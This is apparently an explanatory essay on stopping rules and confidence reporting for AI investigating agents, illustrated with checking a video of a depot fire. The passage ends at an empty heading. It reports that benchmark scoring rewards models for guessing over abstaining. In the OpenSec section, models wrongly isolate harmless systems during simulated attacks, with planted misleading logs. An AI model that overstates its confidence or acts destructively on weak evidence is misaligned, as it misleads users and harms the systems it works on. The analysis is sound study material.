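# When an AI agent should stop investigating, and how it should report its confidence

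## What an investigating agent has to decide

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can run a web search, open a page or measure a shadow on a satellite image, and it uses the results to choose its next action. People now give these agents unsettled questions of fact, such as whether a video shows what its caption describes, why a server went down, or whether a supplier buys from a mine under sanctions. Open-ended verification means checking a claim or explaining an event when nobody knows in advance which evidence will matter or how many steps are needed to find it.

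An investigating agent has to decide when it has seen enough evidence and how much confidence to report. Reporters, intelligence analysts and statisticians were working on both problems long before language models existed. The two decisions are linked, because an agent that misjudges how confident it should be will often also stop too early or too late.

### The depot video

Suppose someone posts a video under the caption "Drone sets fuel depot on fire, 3 March", and an agent has to check it. The caption contains four claims:

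1. the footage is authentic, meaning that a camera recorded it and nobody has faked or altered it;
2. it shows the depot;
3. it dates from 3 March;
4. a drone caused the fire.

The caption is true only if all four links hold, and each has failed or at least been disputed in recent cases. In October 2026 a clip circulated of a missile destroying an airliner at Riyadh's airport. Attacks there had destroyed a Saudia airliner on 8 October, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Missile Striking Saudia Airliner At Airport In Riyadh* (2026), but the clip was fake. Full Fact's *AI video of plane at Riyadh airport exploding circulates online* (2026) identified it as AI-made. A video of a real event can therefore be fake, and showing that it is fake does not disprove the event.

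Genuine footage can show a different place or time from the one claimed. The pictures in Thai PBS's *Russia-Ukraine war footage distorted as recent Iranian strikes on UAE and Bahrain* came from Primorsk, a Russian oil port that Ukraine had attacked. Users shared footage of an August 2025 refinery explosion as new in January 2026, according to Misbar's *Old Footage Circulates as Recent Ukrainian Strike on Russian Oil Refinery* (2026). In the real case most similar to the depot video, both the place and the date were wrong. Users shared a video of a large fire, filmed from a moving vehicle, as a "major strike" on an Israeli oil facility, but Full Fact's *Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel* (2026) identifies it as a market fire in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, in August 2020.

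Cause is the hardest link to establish because the footage may not show it. *Saudi's Ras Tanura oil refinery attacked by Iran?* (Sharon, 2026) recounts three explanations for why the refinery in Saudi Arabia halted operations on 2 March 2026. The first accounts mentioned drones, Saudi officials cited debris from an intercepted Iranian missile, and Iranian military sources blamed Israel. Even an authenticated video of the flames would be consistent with all three.

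The first three links follow newsroom practice fairly closely. First Draft's *Verification as a process* sets out five checks that the trainer Claire Wardle taught to journalists: provenance, source, date, location, and the motive of the person filming. The list omits cause because the checks concern the picture rather than the event. The links also depend on one another. EBU Spotlight's *Mastering video verification and chronolocation for investigative journalism* treats location as the prerequisite for dating footage from shadows, weather or vegetation. An agent that has picked the wrong depot will compare the shadows with the sun's position at the wrong place.

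### The loop

The agent works in a loop. The model writes a query, a tool returns a result that is added to the model's context, and the model then either asks for more or answers. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version in which the model, under general instructions, chooses at each turn whether to search, read more of the text around something it has already found, or give its final answer. The harness, the software around the model, only runs the tools and passes back the results.

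For the depot, the agent might start with a reverse image search for older copies of the footage. If it finds none, it might pull up satellite pictures of the site, see three tanks and a rail siding in the right arrangement, and move on to the weather on 3 March. It could then look for a second video, the operator's statement, fire-service logs or flight-tracking data, with no obvious point at which to stop.

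*DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark that exposes research agents to misleading evidence, has a notation for these decisions. After $t$ searches, the agent has a history $H_t$, which contains the question, its queries and their results. A policy $\pi$ then chooses either another query or "stop". Once the agent stops, after at most $B$ searches, a separate rule $\rho$ turns the history into an answer. The stopping rule is the part of $\pi$ that decides whether to stop, and a stated confidence would be another output of $\rho$. An agent stops prematurely if it hasn't examined evidence that could change the answer and that it still has the resources to examine. It over-searches if it continues when the expected benefit of further searches doesn't justify the resources they use.

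Actual instructions to agents are looser than the notation. The prompt in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) tells the model to stop only when it has a "comprehensive and multi-perspective set of evidence", and then to give a confidence between 0% and 100%. It doesn't make stopping depend on confidence, so a model could follow both instructions and stop at 40%. A prompt in *Explore Before Committing* (2026) comes closer to linking the two, because the model must return either a final answer or a request for more search that lists the unresolved conditions. However, the model may still label its final answer "low" confidence.

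### From evidence to confidence

Probability theory gives the standard account of how confidence ought to move as results come in. Odds are a probability written as a ratio: 50% is 1 to 1, 75% is 3 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then says

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio},$$

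where the prior odds are those before the evidence and the posterior odds those after it.

For the second link, suppose the agent starts at even odds that the video shows the depot, then finds the matching tanks. Suppose also that 60% of videos from the depot would show such a match, as would 20% of videos from other sites. The likelihood ratio is 3, so even odds become 3 to 1, a posterior probability of 75%. Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 200 videos, half from the depot, 60 from the depot and 20 from other sites would match, and 60 out of 80 is 75%. The result depends a good deal on the starting odds. If they were 1 to 9, the same match would raise the probability only to 25%.

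Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds in the same way, provided the pieces are independent of each other given whether the claim is true or false. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) uses this in a stopping rule for yes-or-no questions, under which the agent continues until one answer reaches a required posterior probability. If that requirement is 95%, the agent needs odds of 19 to 1. If it starts at even odds and each clue has a likelihood ratio of 3, it stops after the third clue, at 27 to 1, or 96%.

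Now suppose the agent has overrated its clues, and each one really multiplies the odds by only 1.5. It still stops after three clues and reports 96% confidence, but the true odds are about 3.4 to 1, or 77%. It would have needed eight such clues to meet its own standard. The error came from the agent's estimate of the clues, not from the stopping rule. If the agent underrates its clues instead, it keeps searching after it has enough evidence.

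Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *LEV*, measured a similar failure in a model that decides how often to rerun its own layers before answering, rather than how often to search. They set a confidence threshold using questions with known answers, then used it to decide when the model should stop. This worked no better than giving fixed shares of the questions more or fewer reruns regardless of confidence, because the model's early answers were overconfident on new data. Their alternative was to predict whether the current answer already matched the one the model would reach at full depth. That method needs no answer key, which makes it attractive for open questions, but an answer that more reruns wouldn't change can still be wrong.

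Good average results can hide unreliable predictions. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examined predictors that estimate partway through an agent's run whether it will succeed. The pooled figures looked harmless, but the predictions for particular targets remained miscalibrated.

An agent can judge the evidence soundly and still stop at the wrong time. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) labels early stopping overconfidence and late stopping underconfidence. Those labels seem too simple, because the agents that Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* mostly kept querying a source after they had called its results useless.

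### Scoring stated confidence

To find out whether an agent's confidence is wrong, someone has to compare it with the truth over many answers. As a small example, suppose an agent checked ten videos and the truth about each later came out. It gave 90% confidence on five of them and was right about four. It gave 60% confidence on the other five and was right about two.

An agent is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. This agent is overconfident by 10 percentage points in the first group and by 20 in the second. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by group size, and here it is 0.15.

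Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the bet wins on 12 pairs, ties on 10 and loses on 2, AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

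The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01, and a wrong one scores 0.81. The Brier score for the ten answers is 0.225.

In a second version, the agent gives the same ten answers but reports 60% confidence in each, which is its average accuracy. In a third, it corrects the original figures to 80% and 40%.

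| Confidence stated on the two groups of five | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 |

The agent that always says 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to trust. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can push ECE toward zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, while the Brier score rewards honest probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the decomposition behind this. The Brier score is a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for telling easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on how often the agent is right. In the example, that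 last term is 0.24. The penalty is 0.025 and the credit is 0.04 for the first agent, and both are zero for the constant one.

The difference matters when an agent's confidence determines what it does. Suppose the agent may report an answer only if its confidence is at least 75%, and must otherwise abstain by passing the video to a person. The 80-and-40 agent reports five answers, four of them right, and passes on the other five videos. The constant agent passes on all ten. If the threshold were 50%, it would report all ten answers, including the wrong ones.

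Ten answers are far too few for a real test. One lucky guess in a group of five raises that group's accuracy by 20 percentage points. ECE also depends on where the tester draws the boundaries between groups.

### Why a quiz is easier

Unlike a quiz question, the fourth link of the depot claim has no list of options or answer key. This makes the likelihood ratio hard to estimate, because calculating it requires the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, and "false" covers every other cause, including those the agent has not thought of. Suppose witnesses heard a bang before the first flames, and a drone strike would produce such reports 60% of the time. If the only other possible cause is a leaking valve, which would produce them 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 12. If falling missile debris is as likely a cause as the valve and would produce them 55% of the time, the average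 for the two alternatives is 30% and the ratio falls to 2. Starting from even odds, the agent should then report 67% confidence in a drone strike instead of 92%. The answer can also be hard to grade. If air defences shot a drone down and the wreckage lit the fuel, it isn't obvious whether "a drone caused the fire" counts as right.

Sources in open-ended work may also share an origin. Soch Fact Check found the same recording of the Ajman market fire at least 25 times on X in June 2026. An agent that gave each post a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and multiplied the ratios as if the posts were independent would go from even odds to about 95 to 1. News reports can also share a source. After real explosions at refineries in Romania and Hungary, false stories spread of a third fire in Slovakia, and many of them cited one obscure website, according to the Kyiv Independent. Asking a second AI agent may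 not help much, because agents with similar training can agree by making the same mistake, as Lin and colleagues warn.

Often no one ever learns the correct answer. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but the depot's owner may publish nothing and the governments involved may never agree. Nobody can fill in the table above without knowing whether each answer was right. Feedback is also missing within a single run. Zhang and colleagues had to build an artificial search environment because real tools don't show whether the last result helped or whether a failing source will recover. Testers therefore measure calibration mostly on questions whose answers they already have and assume that it holds for the rest. However, the confidence threshold that Song and colleagues tested transferred poorly to new data.

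## Setting the question, the cost of error and the standard of proof

Before the first search, someone should write down what the agent is trying to find out and what would settle it. If the agent does this after it has seen some results, it can easily fit the question to them. UN investigators work in this order. The United Nations' *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions*, guidance from 2015 for bodies that look into human rights abuses, makes detailed terms of reference the first step and says they should name the standard of proof. For the depot video, the terms might look like this:

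| To fix in advance | Depot video |
|---|---|
| Claim | The video shows this depot burning on 3 March, local time, in a fire started by a drone or its wreckage |
| Rival causes | Debris from a missile; an accident at the depot; none of these |
| Deciding evidence | Older copies of the video; satellite images from 2 and 4 March; drone parts at the site; footage from before the first flames |
| Budget | 40 searches or two hours |
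| If the budget runs out | Pass the case to a person, with the evidence so far |

The first row settles in advance whether a drone that air defences shot down onto the tanks would count. It also gives the agent a claim that evidence could disprove. A satellite image showing the tanks already burnt out on 2 March would do so, whereas almost no finding could disprove "the fire may be linked to drone activity".

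The last row matters because an agent that has run out of searches may be tempted to give its best guess. Running out isn't evidence about the fire, so it shouldn't lower the standard. (Whether each search is worth its cost is a separate calculation.)

### None of these

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a guide from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, tells investigators to develop several working hypotheses and favour none of them. But the list may not include the true explanation. For example, investigators looking into a fire at a depot might not consider that someone started it from inside.

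Suppose the agent has settled the first three links and only the cause is open. It starts with 40% on a drone, 30% on missile debris, 20% on an accident and 10% on "none of these". It then learns that no missile flew that day and that the depot's logs show no leak. Say the first finding cuts the weight of missile debris by a factor of 50, the second does the same to an accident, and neither affects the other explanations. The weights are now 40, 0.6, 0.4 and 10, which puts a drone at 78% and "none of these" at 20%. Without "none of these" on the list, the agent would have reported 98% for a drone despite having no direct evidence of one.

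There is no formula for the starting weight of "none of these", but the best guide is probably how often earlier investigations ended with a cause that wasn't on the first list. A high weight makes it hard to confirm an explanation by ruling out the others, which seems right, but direct evidence can still confirm one. If drone parts at the site are 20 times more probable under the drone explanation than under any other, finding them raises the probability of that explanation from 78% to about 99%.

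### Turning losses into thresholds

How sure the agent must be depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose that confirming a false caption costs 9 units, denying a true one costs 6, and referring the video to a person costs 0.5. Correct answers cost nothing. If $p$ is the probability that the caption is true, the expected losses are

$$\text{confirm: } 9(1-p), \qquad \text{deny: } 6p, \qquad \text{refer: } 0.5.$$

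Confirming has a lower expected loss than referring when $9(1-p) < 0.5$, which means $p$ above 94.4%. Denying has a lower expected loss than referring when $6p < 0.5$, which means $p$ below 8.3%. Between these thresholds, the agent should abstain and refer the video. At 80%, for instance, the expected loss is 1.8 for confirming and 4.8 for denying.

Without the option to refer, there would be a single threshold at $p = 60\%$, where $9(1-p) = 6p$. Either answer has an expected cost of 3.6 there, and the better answer has a lower expected cost at any other probability, so a referral that costs more than 3.6 is never worth making.

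| Costs | Deny below | Confirm above |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 8.3% | 94.4% |
| False confirmation costs 50 | 8.3% | 99.0% |
| False denial costs 2 | 25.0% | 94.4% |
| Referral costs 2 | 33.3% | 77.8% |
| Referral costs 4 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

As long as referral is worth using, each threshold depends on the cost of referral and the cost of one kind of error. Raising the cost of false confirmations therefore doesn't change the threshold for denying. The cost of referral should also include mistakes made by the person who receives the case. If those add 0.4 on average, the cost of referral rises to 0.9, and the thresholds move to 15% and 90%.

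This is a version of Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the simple case in which either error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of $c$. The agent should say yes if the probability of yes is above $1-c$, say no if it is below $c$, and abstain in between. If $c$ is 0.2, the upper threshold is 80%, so the agent should say yes whether the probability is 88% or 96%. An agent that is clearly past its threshold therefore doesn't need a more exact figure.

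The agent's estimate does need to fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far from the true probabilities. The agent in the previous section that overrated its clues reported 96% when the true figure was 77%. Under the depot costs, it would confirm at an expected loss of about 2.1, whereas a referral would have cost 0.5.

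### Legal standards of proof

Courts and investigators use named standards of proof. International courts usually apply the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, as OHCHR notes. UN commissions of inquiry don't, because they don't decide guilt. According to the United Nations guidance, they have mostly used "reasonable suspicion" or "reasonable grounds to believe", and less often the "balance of probabilities", which ordinarily means more likely than not.

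These standards can be read as probability thresholds set by the losses from each kind of error. With two possible answers and no option to refer the case, the threshold is the loss from a false confirmation divided by the sum of the losses from a false confirmation and a false rejection. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%, the balance of probabilities. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, and if it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is about 99%.

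Reasonable suspicion doesn't require guilt to be more likely than not. Police can reasonably suspect three people of a theft that only one of them committed, even though at most one of the three can be more than 50% likely to have done it. Reasonable suspicion is enough to justify a next step, such as further investigation, but not to establish who did it. The UN commission on Darfur, for example, used this standard to identify people who might "reasonably be suspected" of involvement in a crime.

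The guidance defines these standards in words, without percentages, and the words can be ambiguous. It lists the 2010 mission on Israel's attacks on an aid flotilla under "balance of probabilities", but that mission decided matters so that all its members "felt sure of their conclusions", which sounds much stricter than more likely than not. A number would remove the ambiguity. Software can apply it, an editor who dislikes it can trace it back to how bad each kind of error was judged to be, and anyone can later check whether at least 94.4% of the captions the agent confirmed were true.

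The 94.4% threshold is less exact than it looks. If the newsroom can only narrow the loss from a false confirmation to between 5 and 20, the threshold could be anywhere from 90% to 97.5%. The probability compared with this threshold comes from estimated likelihood ratios, which may be even less precise.

A bigger problem is that a claim can be highly probable even when the agent has no evidence about the specific incident. If 96% of the captions an account has posted were true, an agent relying on probability alone could confirm the next one without looking at the video. UN commissions would not accept that, because their usual formula requires a reliable body of material about the incident itself, consistent with other information. It is probably better to require both a probability above the threshold and at least one piece of evidence about this particular fire for each of the four links.

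The agent may not know who will rely on its work. OHCHR advises investigators in that position to collect and preserve material so that it can be used in as many jurisdictions as possible. Likewise, an agent that stops investigating once it meets a newsroom's standard of proof should keep the evidence in a form that a court could examine.

### Stating the threshold in the task

A threshold is useful only if the agent follows it, and the usual way of scoring models rewards them for guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. Search tools don't remove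 this incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score when a search finds nothing.

A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Developers choose and tune their models partly by such scores, so models plausibly learn to guess from this scoring. The same researchers trace some false answers to earlier training, so scoring isn't the only cause.

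Their remedy is to put a confidence target $t$ in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. The depot's 94.4% corresponds to a penalty of 17. Compared with a referral, a correct confirmation saves 0.5 units and a wrong one costs an extra 8.5, which is 17 times as much.

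Models have followed such targets only loosely. Kalai and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the target rose, but at targets of 75% and 90% they would have scored better by never answering. Scores improved when each model answered twice and abstained if its answers differed.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At a target of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Abstention depended heavily on whether the prompt offered it as an option and hardly at all on the target, so frequent abstention doesn't show that an agent is applying its threshold.

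Small changes in wording can also matter. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and with 13 of them the model abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%.

Training helps somewhat. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found one reason earlier attempts had failed. The training method compared several answers to the same question and divided their scores by the spread within the group. When a group contained only two different scores, as most mixed groups did, this division removed the effect of the penalty's size, so losing 9 points had no more influence on training than losing 1. They removed that step and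 scaled the rewards to keep training stable. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target, but at the 90% target its accuracy was still about 9 percentage points too low.

The alternative is to let the harness, rather than the model, compare the model's confidence with the threshold and decide whether to answer. Moon tried this with each model's own estimate that its answer was correct, after adjusting the estimates against known answers. The share of questions answered fell as it should, from 46% at a target of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But when Moon applied an adjustment made on one set of trivia questions to another set with more obscure subjects, the result at 75% was worse than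 never answering. For an investigating agent, it seems safer to have the harness apply the threshold, provided that someone has checked the agent's confidence on similar cases. These experiments, too, used only questions with known answers.

### When the answer triggers an action

Some agents act on their conclusions. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) put four models in charge of responding to simulated cyberattacks. Each model could read logs, alerts and emails, some of which the attacker had planted to mislead it. It could also isolate a computer, block an internet domain or reset a user's account. Each model played 40 episodes. It had 15 steps in each, during which the attack continued unless the model contained it.

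Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they also acted against harmless targets. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took its first containment action at about step 4, and it took at least one wrong containment action in 82.5% of its episodes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about step 11 and took a wrong action in 45% of its episodes. Barnes calls these percentages false positive rates, but every episode contained a real attack, so they don't show how often a model would raise a false alarm when there is no attack.

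Waiting longer also helped Sonnet less than the figures suggest. It took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes, and it made at least one wrong move in 18 of the other 25, or 72%. The comparable rates were 83% for GPT-5.2, 77% for Gemini 3 and 70% for DeepSeek 3.2. Much of Sonnet's lower overall error rate came from not acting at all. The four models looked up trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions, depending on the model.

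The scoring was lenient as well. A correct containment action earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 0.5, so acting raised the expected score whenever the action had more than a one-in-three chance of being correct. Penalties were also capped, so mistakes beyond the cap lost no further points. Barnes acknowledges that a model could score well this way while failing in practice, since isolating the wrong server can take a business offline.

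The agent can report that a server may be compromised on fairly weak evidence, because a mistaken report wastes only a few minutes of an analyst's time. Isolating the server requires stronger evidence. Suppose a wrongful isolation does 20 units of harm, and waiting for a person does 2 if the attack is real and none otherwise. The agent should then isolate the server only if the probability of a real attack is above 20/22, or about 91%. At 80%, it should report its suspicion and wait.

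Acting doesn't always need the higher threshold, though. If the attacker is minutes away from the customer database and waiting would mean a loss of 60, the agent should isolate the server at any probability above 25%. The threshold for the depot video also depends on the action. A probability of 95% is enough for the newsroom to confirm the caption, but a government thinking of retaliating for the strike should demand much more.

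## Weighing sources and checking that they are independent

Open-source investigators, who work from publicly available material, have a fairly settled routine for a video like the one of the depot. They look for the earliest copy, find out who posted it, match the scene to satellite images, and date it from shadows, weather or other footage. None of these checks covers all four links in the caption, and most are better at refuting a claim than confirming it.

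| Check | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Search for earlier copies | Filming on 3 March, if a copy is reliably older | Older copies that the search missed |
| Examine the account | That its owner filmed the fire | Whether someone else filmed it at the depot |
| Match landmarks to satellite images | The wrong site | The date, the cause, and whether the footage is synthetic |
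| Measure shadows | The wrong season or time of day | The year, and dates close to 3 March |
| Compare the weather | Days with clearly different weather | All other days with similar weather |
| Find other footage | An invented fire, if the second person has no link to the first | The cause, unless a camera was running beforehand |

Posts can disappear, so the agent should first save the video and the page around it. Its log should record the address, the time of capture and a hash (a short code computed from the file, which changes if anyone alters the file). A matching hash proves that the saved copy is unchanged, but not that the video was genuine. The log should also include searches that found nothing, so a reviewer can see where the agent looked.

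To find earlier copies, the agent runs several frames through reverse image searches. These searches can miss footage that has been cropped or mirrored, and the first copy may have circulated in a private chat. The agent can also misjudge when a post appeared because of time zones. When a post is stamped 22:30 on 2 March in London time, it is already 01:30 on 3 March at a depot three hours ahead.

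Someone who posts as a local witness to a fire may be on another continent. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) covers ways to find out where an account is based. If the account is based far away, its owner probably didn't film the fire, but may have reposted a real video. The agent should then look for the person who filmed the video and ask for the original file.

Satellite images need checking too. Strick describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that someone had hidden on Yandex Maps under copied squares of trees, though images from other providers showed the buildings. An agent that used only one map could reject the right place.

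An agent trying to identify the site shown in a video could also accept the wrong one. If one site in five has three tanks and a rail siding in the right arrangement, an agent that compares the video with ten wrong sites has an 89% chance of finding at least one match. It needs more distinctive details, such as a patched tank roof.

Shadows are better evidence of the time than of the date. The height of an upright object divided by the length of its shadow is the tangent of the sun's elevation, so a 10-metre tank with a 12-metre shadow on level ground puts the sun about 40° above the horizon. At a known place and date, that elevation occurs once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the shadow's direction shows which it is. The sun takes almost the same path on 3 March every year, and again around 10 October. In early March its noon elevation changes by only about 0.4° a day, so a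 2° measurement error is enough to confuse 3 March with a date five days earlier or later.

### Asking a model for the location

A model can also suggest a location from the picture alone. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes 500 tests of this that the investigative group ran in June 2025, using 25 of its own holiday photos, taken on every continent. Answers scored from 0, for no attempt, to 10, for an accurate and specific location. OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first, and Google Lens, an image search tool, beat most of the models.

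Two months later, Bellingcat repeated the trial with newer models, leaving out five photos it had since published. Google's AI Mode now came first, while GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high. One photo showed a seaside hotel and a Ferris wheel in Noordwijk, the Netherlands. Most of the older models had named the right country but the wrong town, and many chose Scheveningen, which also has a Ferris wheel. Two versions of GPT-5 chose a beach in France, and only AI Mode named Noordwijk.

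The test used only twenty photos. Abstaining earned the lowest score, so a model lost nothing by guessing. Even the best tools sometimes confidently gave the wrong location.

Models have improved since then. In September 2026 Anthropic claimed that its models were approaching "superhuman" ability to locate outdoor photos. Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested that claim for Bellingcat in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* and found big improvements, but concluded that humans still played a key role.

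*GeoGuesser Bench* (2026) placed 23 agents in real Street View scenes that they could explore. The best agent did worse than an expert. Many agents failed because they abstained or ran out of steps before answering, not because they had misread the scene. These failures differ from the confident errors of 2025, but the benchmark counts abstentions as failures, so it can't show which abstentions were sensible.

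The agent should treat a model's suggestion as a lead to check against satellite images. Locating a photo is only part of verifying it, and CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* is pessimistic about that wider task.

### Turning a check into a likelihood ratio

The agent can base a check's likelihood ratio on its past results. Suppose someone has tested the search for earlier copies on videos whose history is known, and it found an older copy for 70% of the recycled videos and a wrongly dated "older" copy for 1% of the new ones.

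If the search finds an older copy of the depot video, the likelihood ratio for the video being new is 0.01/0.70, or 1/70. From even odds, the probability that it is new falls to about 1%. If the search finds nothing, the ratio is 0.99/0.30, or 3.3, and the probability rises only to 77%. The same check can therefore provide strong evidence against a claim or modest evidence for it.

The percentages should come from videos similar to the one being checked. A search that finds most recycled war footage may do much worse on footage of a local fire that few people have shared.

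### The Admiralty system

When the evidence is a person's report, intelligence services often grade it with the Admiralty system, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses. A letter grades the source and a number grades the information. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, set out both scales, which amount to this:

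| Letter | The source | Number | The information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | can be relied on completely | 1 | is fully credible |
| B | is usually reliable | 2 | is probably true |
| C | is fairly reliable | 3 | may be true |
| D | is often unreliable | 4 | is doubtful |
| E | is unreliable | 5 | is unlikely to be true |
| F | has no record to judge by | 6 | can't be judged true or false |

If a fire chief with a good record says a drone hit the depot, and nothing else yet supports or contradicts that, the report might get B3. A new anonymous account gets F, which means its record is unknown, not that it is worse than E.

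The two grades are supposed to be independent, because a good source can be wrong and a bad one right. In practice, analysts mostly give matching grades. Baker and colleagues found in 1968 that codes such as A1, B2 and C3 were the most common. In a 1975 experiment, Samet compared the probabilities that US Army captains gave to different codes with the captains' choices between reports carrying those codes. The probabilities and choices didn't clearly agree in a third of the cases.

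In later experiments, 74 Canadian and British analysts, and then 175 members of the public, rated the same codes twice. Researchers had expected mismatched codes, such as A5, to get the least stable ratings. An earlier study had found this, but the result depended largely on its rule for scoring disagreement. Under a different rule, the analysts were least consistent on codes whose two grades matched.

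People also disagree about what the codes mean. Karvetski and Mandel asked 227 Canadian graduates how likely a report with a given code was to be accurate. They also cite unpublished answers from 82 intelligence experts. If a source is right about a yes-or-no question with probability $r$, whichever answer is true, its report has a likelihood ratio of $r/(1-r)$.

| Code | Graduates' average | Ratio | Experts' average | Ratio |
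|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 83% | 4.9 | 93% | 13.3 |
| C3 | 59% | 1.4 | 61% | 1.6 |
| F3 | 44% | 0.8 | 53% | 1.1 |

An A1 report carries almost three times as much weight under the experts' figures as under the graduates'. The graduates' average for F3 is below 50%. Taken literally, that average would make a report from an unknown source count slightly against its own claim.

An agent can also count evidence twice. Under older NATO guidance, grade 1 meant that other sources had confirmed the information. If the agent gives the fire chief's report a 1 because a witness agrees, and then multiplies in the witness's ratio, it has counted the witness's report twice. An agent should probably record the source's past accuracy and any supporting reports separately, and use the letter and number only as a summary for human readers.

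### Circular reporting

Suppose three news sites each report that a drone hit the depot, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 3. If their reporters found this out separately, the ratios multiply to 27. If all three sites copied one social media post, the combined ratio stays at about 3, and an agent that started at even odds should report 75% instead of 96%. The combined ratio may be slightly higher than 3 if the sites do some checking. For example, if a site would repeat a true post 90% of the time and a false one 75% of the time, each of the two extra copies has a ratio of 1.2, and the combined ratio is 4.3.

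Often the agent doesn't know whether the reports share an origin. Say each site would report a drone strike 60% of the time if there was one and 20% of the time if there wasn't. Three independent sites would all report it with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$ if it happened and $0.2^3 = 0.008$ if it didn't. If the sites all copy the same post, those probabilities are simply 0.6 and 0.2. With a 10% chance of copying, whether or not the claim is true, the ratio for the three reports is

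$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.216 + 0.1 \times 0.6}{0.9 \times 0.008 + 0.1 \times 0.2} \approx 9.4.$$

So a 10% chance of a shared origin cuts the ratio by about two-thirds. Three reporters working separately would rarely make the same mistake, so if the story is false, copying is the most likely reason they agree. On these figures, a fourth matching report would lower the ratio to 8.2, because it makes copying more likely. Showing that the first three reports were independent would raise the ratio to 27. The agent would therefore gain more from tracing the origins of the reports it has than from finding another.

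To check whether articles are independent, the agent follows their links and credits back to the first post and compares publication times. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common source than shared facts, because accurate reports will agree anyway. If three articles misspell a depot's name in the same way, they probably have a common source.

Two reports can be independent on one claim but not on another. If two people film a depot fire from opposite sides, their videos are independent evidence that the fire happened. But if both say a drone caused it because they heard that on the same radio bulletin, their statements count as only one piece of evidence about the cause. The agent should record where each report got each claim, and use one likelihood ratio per origin.

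Correctly tracing a claim to its original source doesn't help if that source lied, as the informant known as Curveball did about Iraqi biological weapons before the 2003 invasion.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

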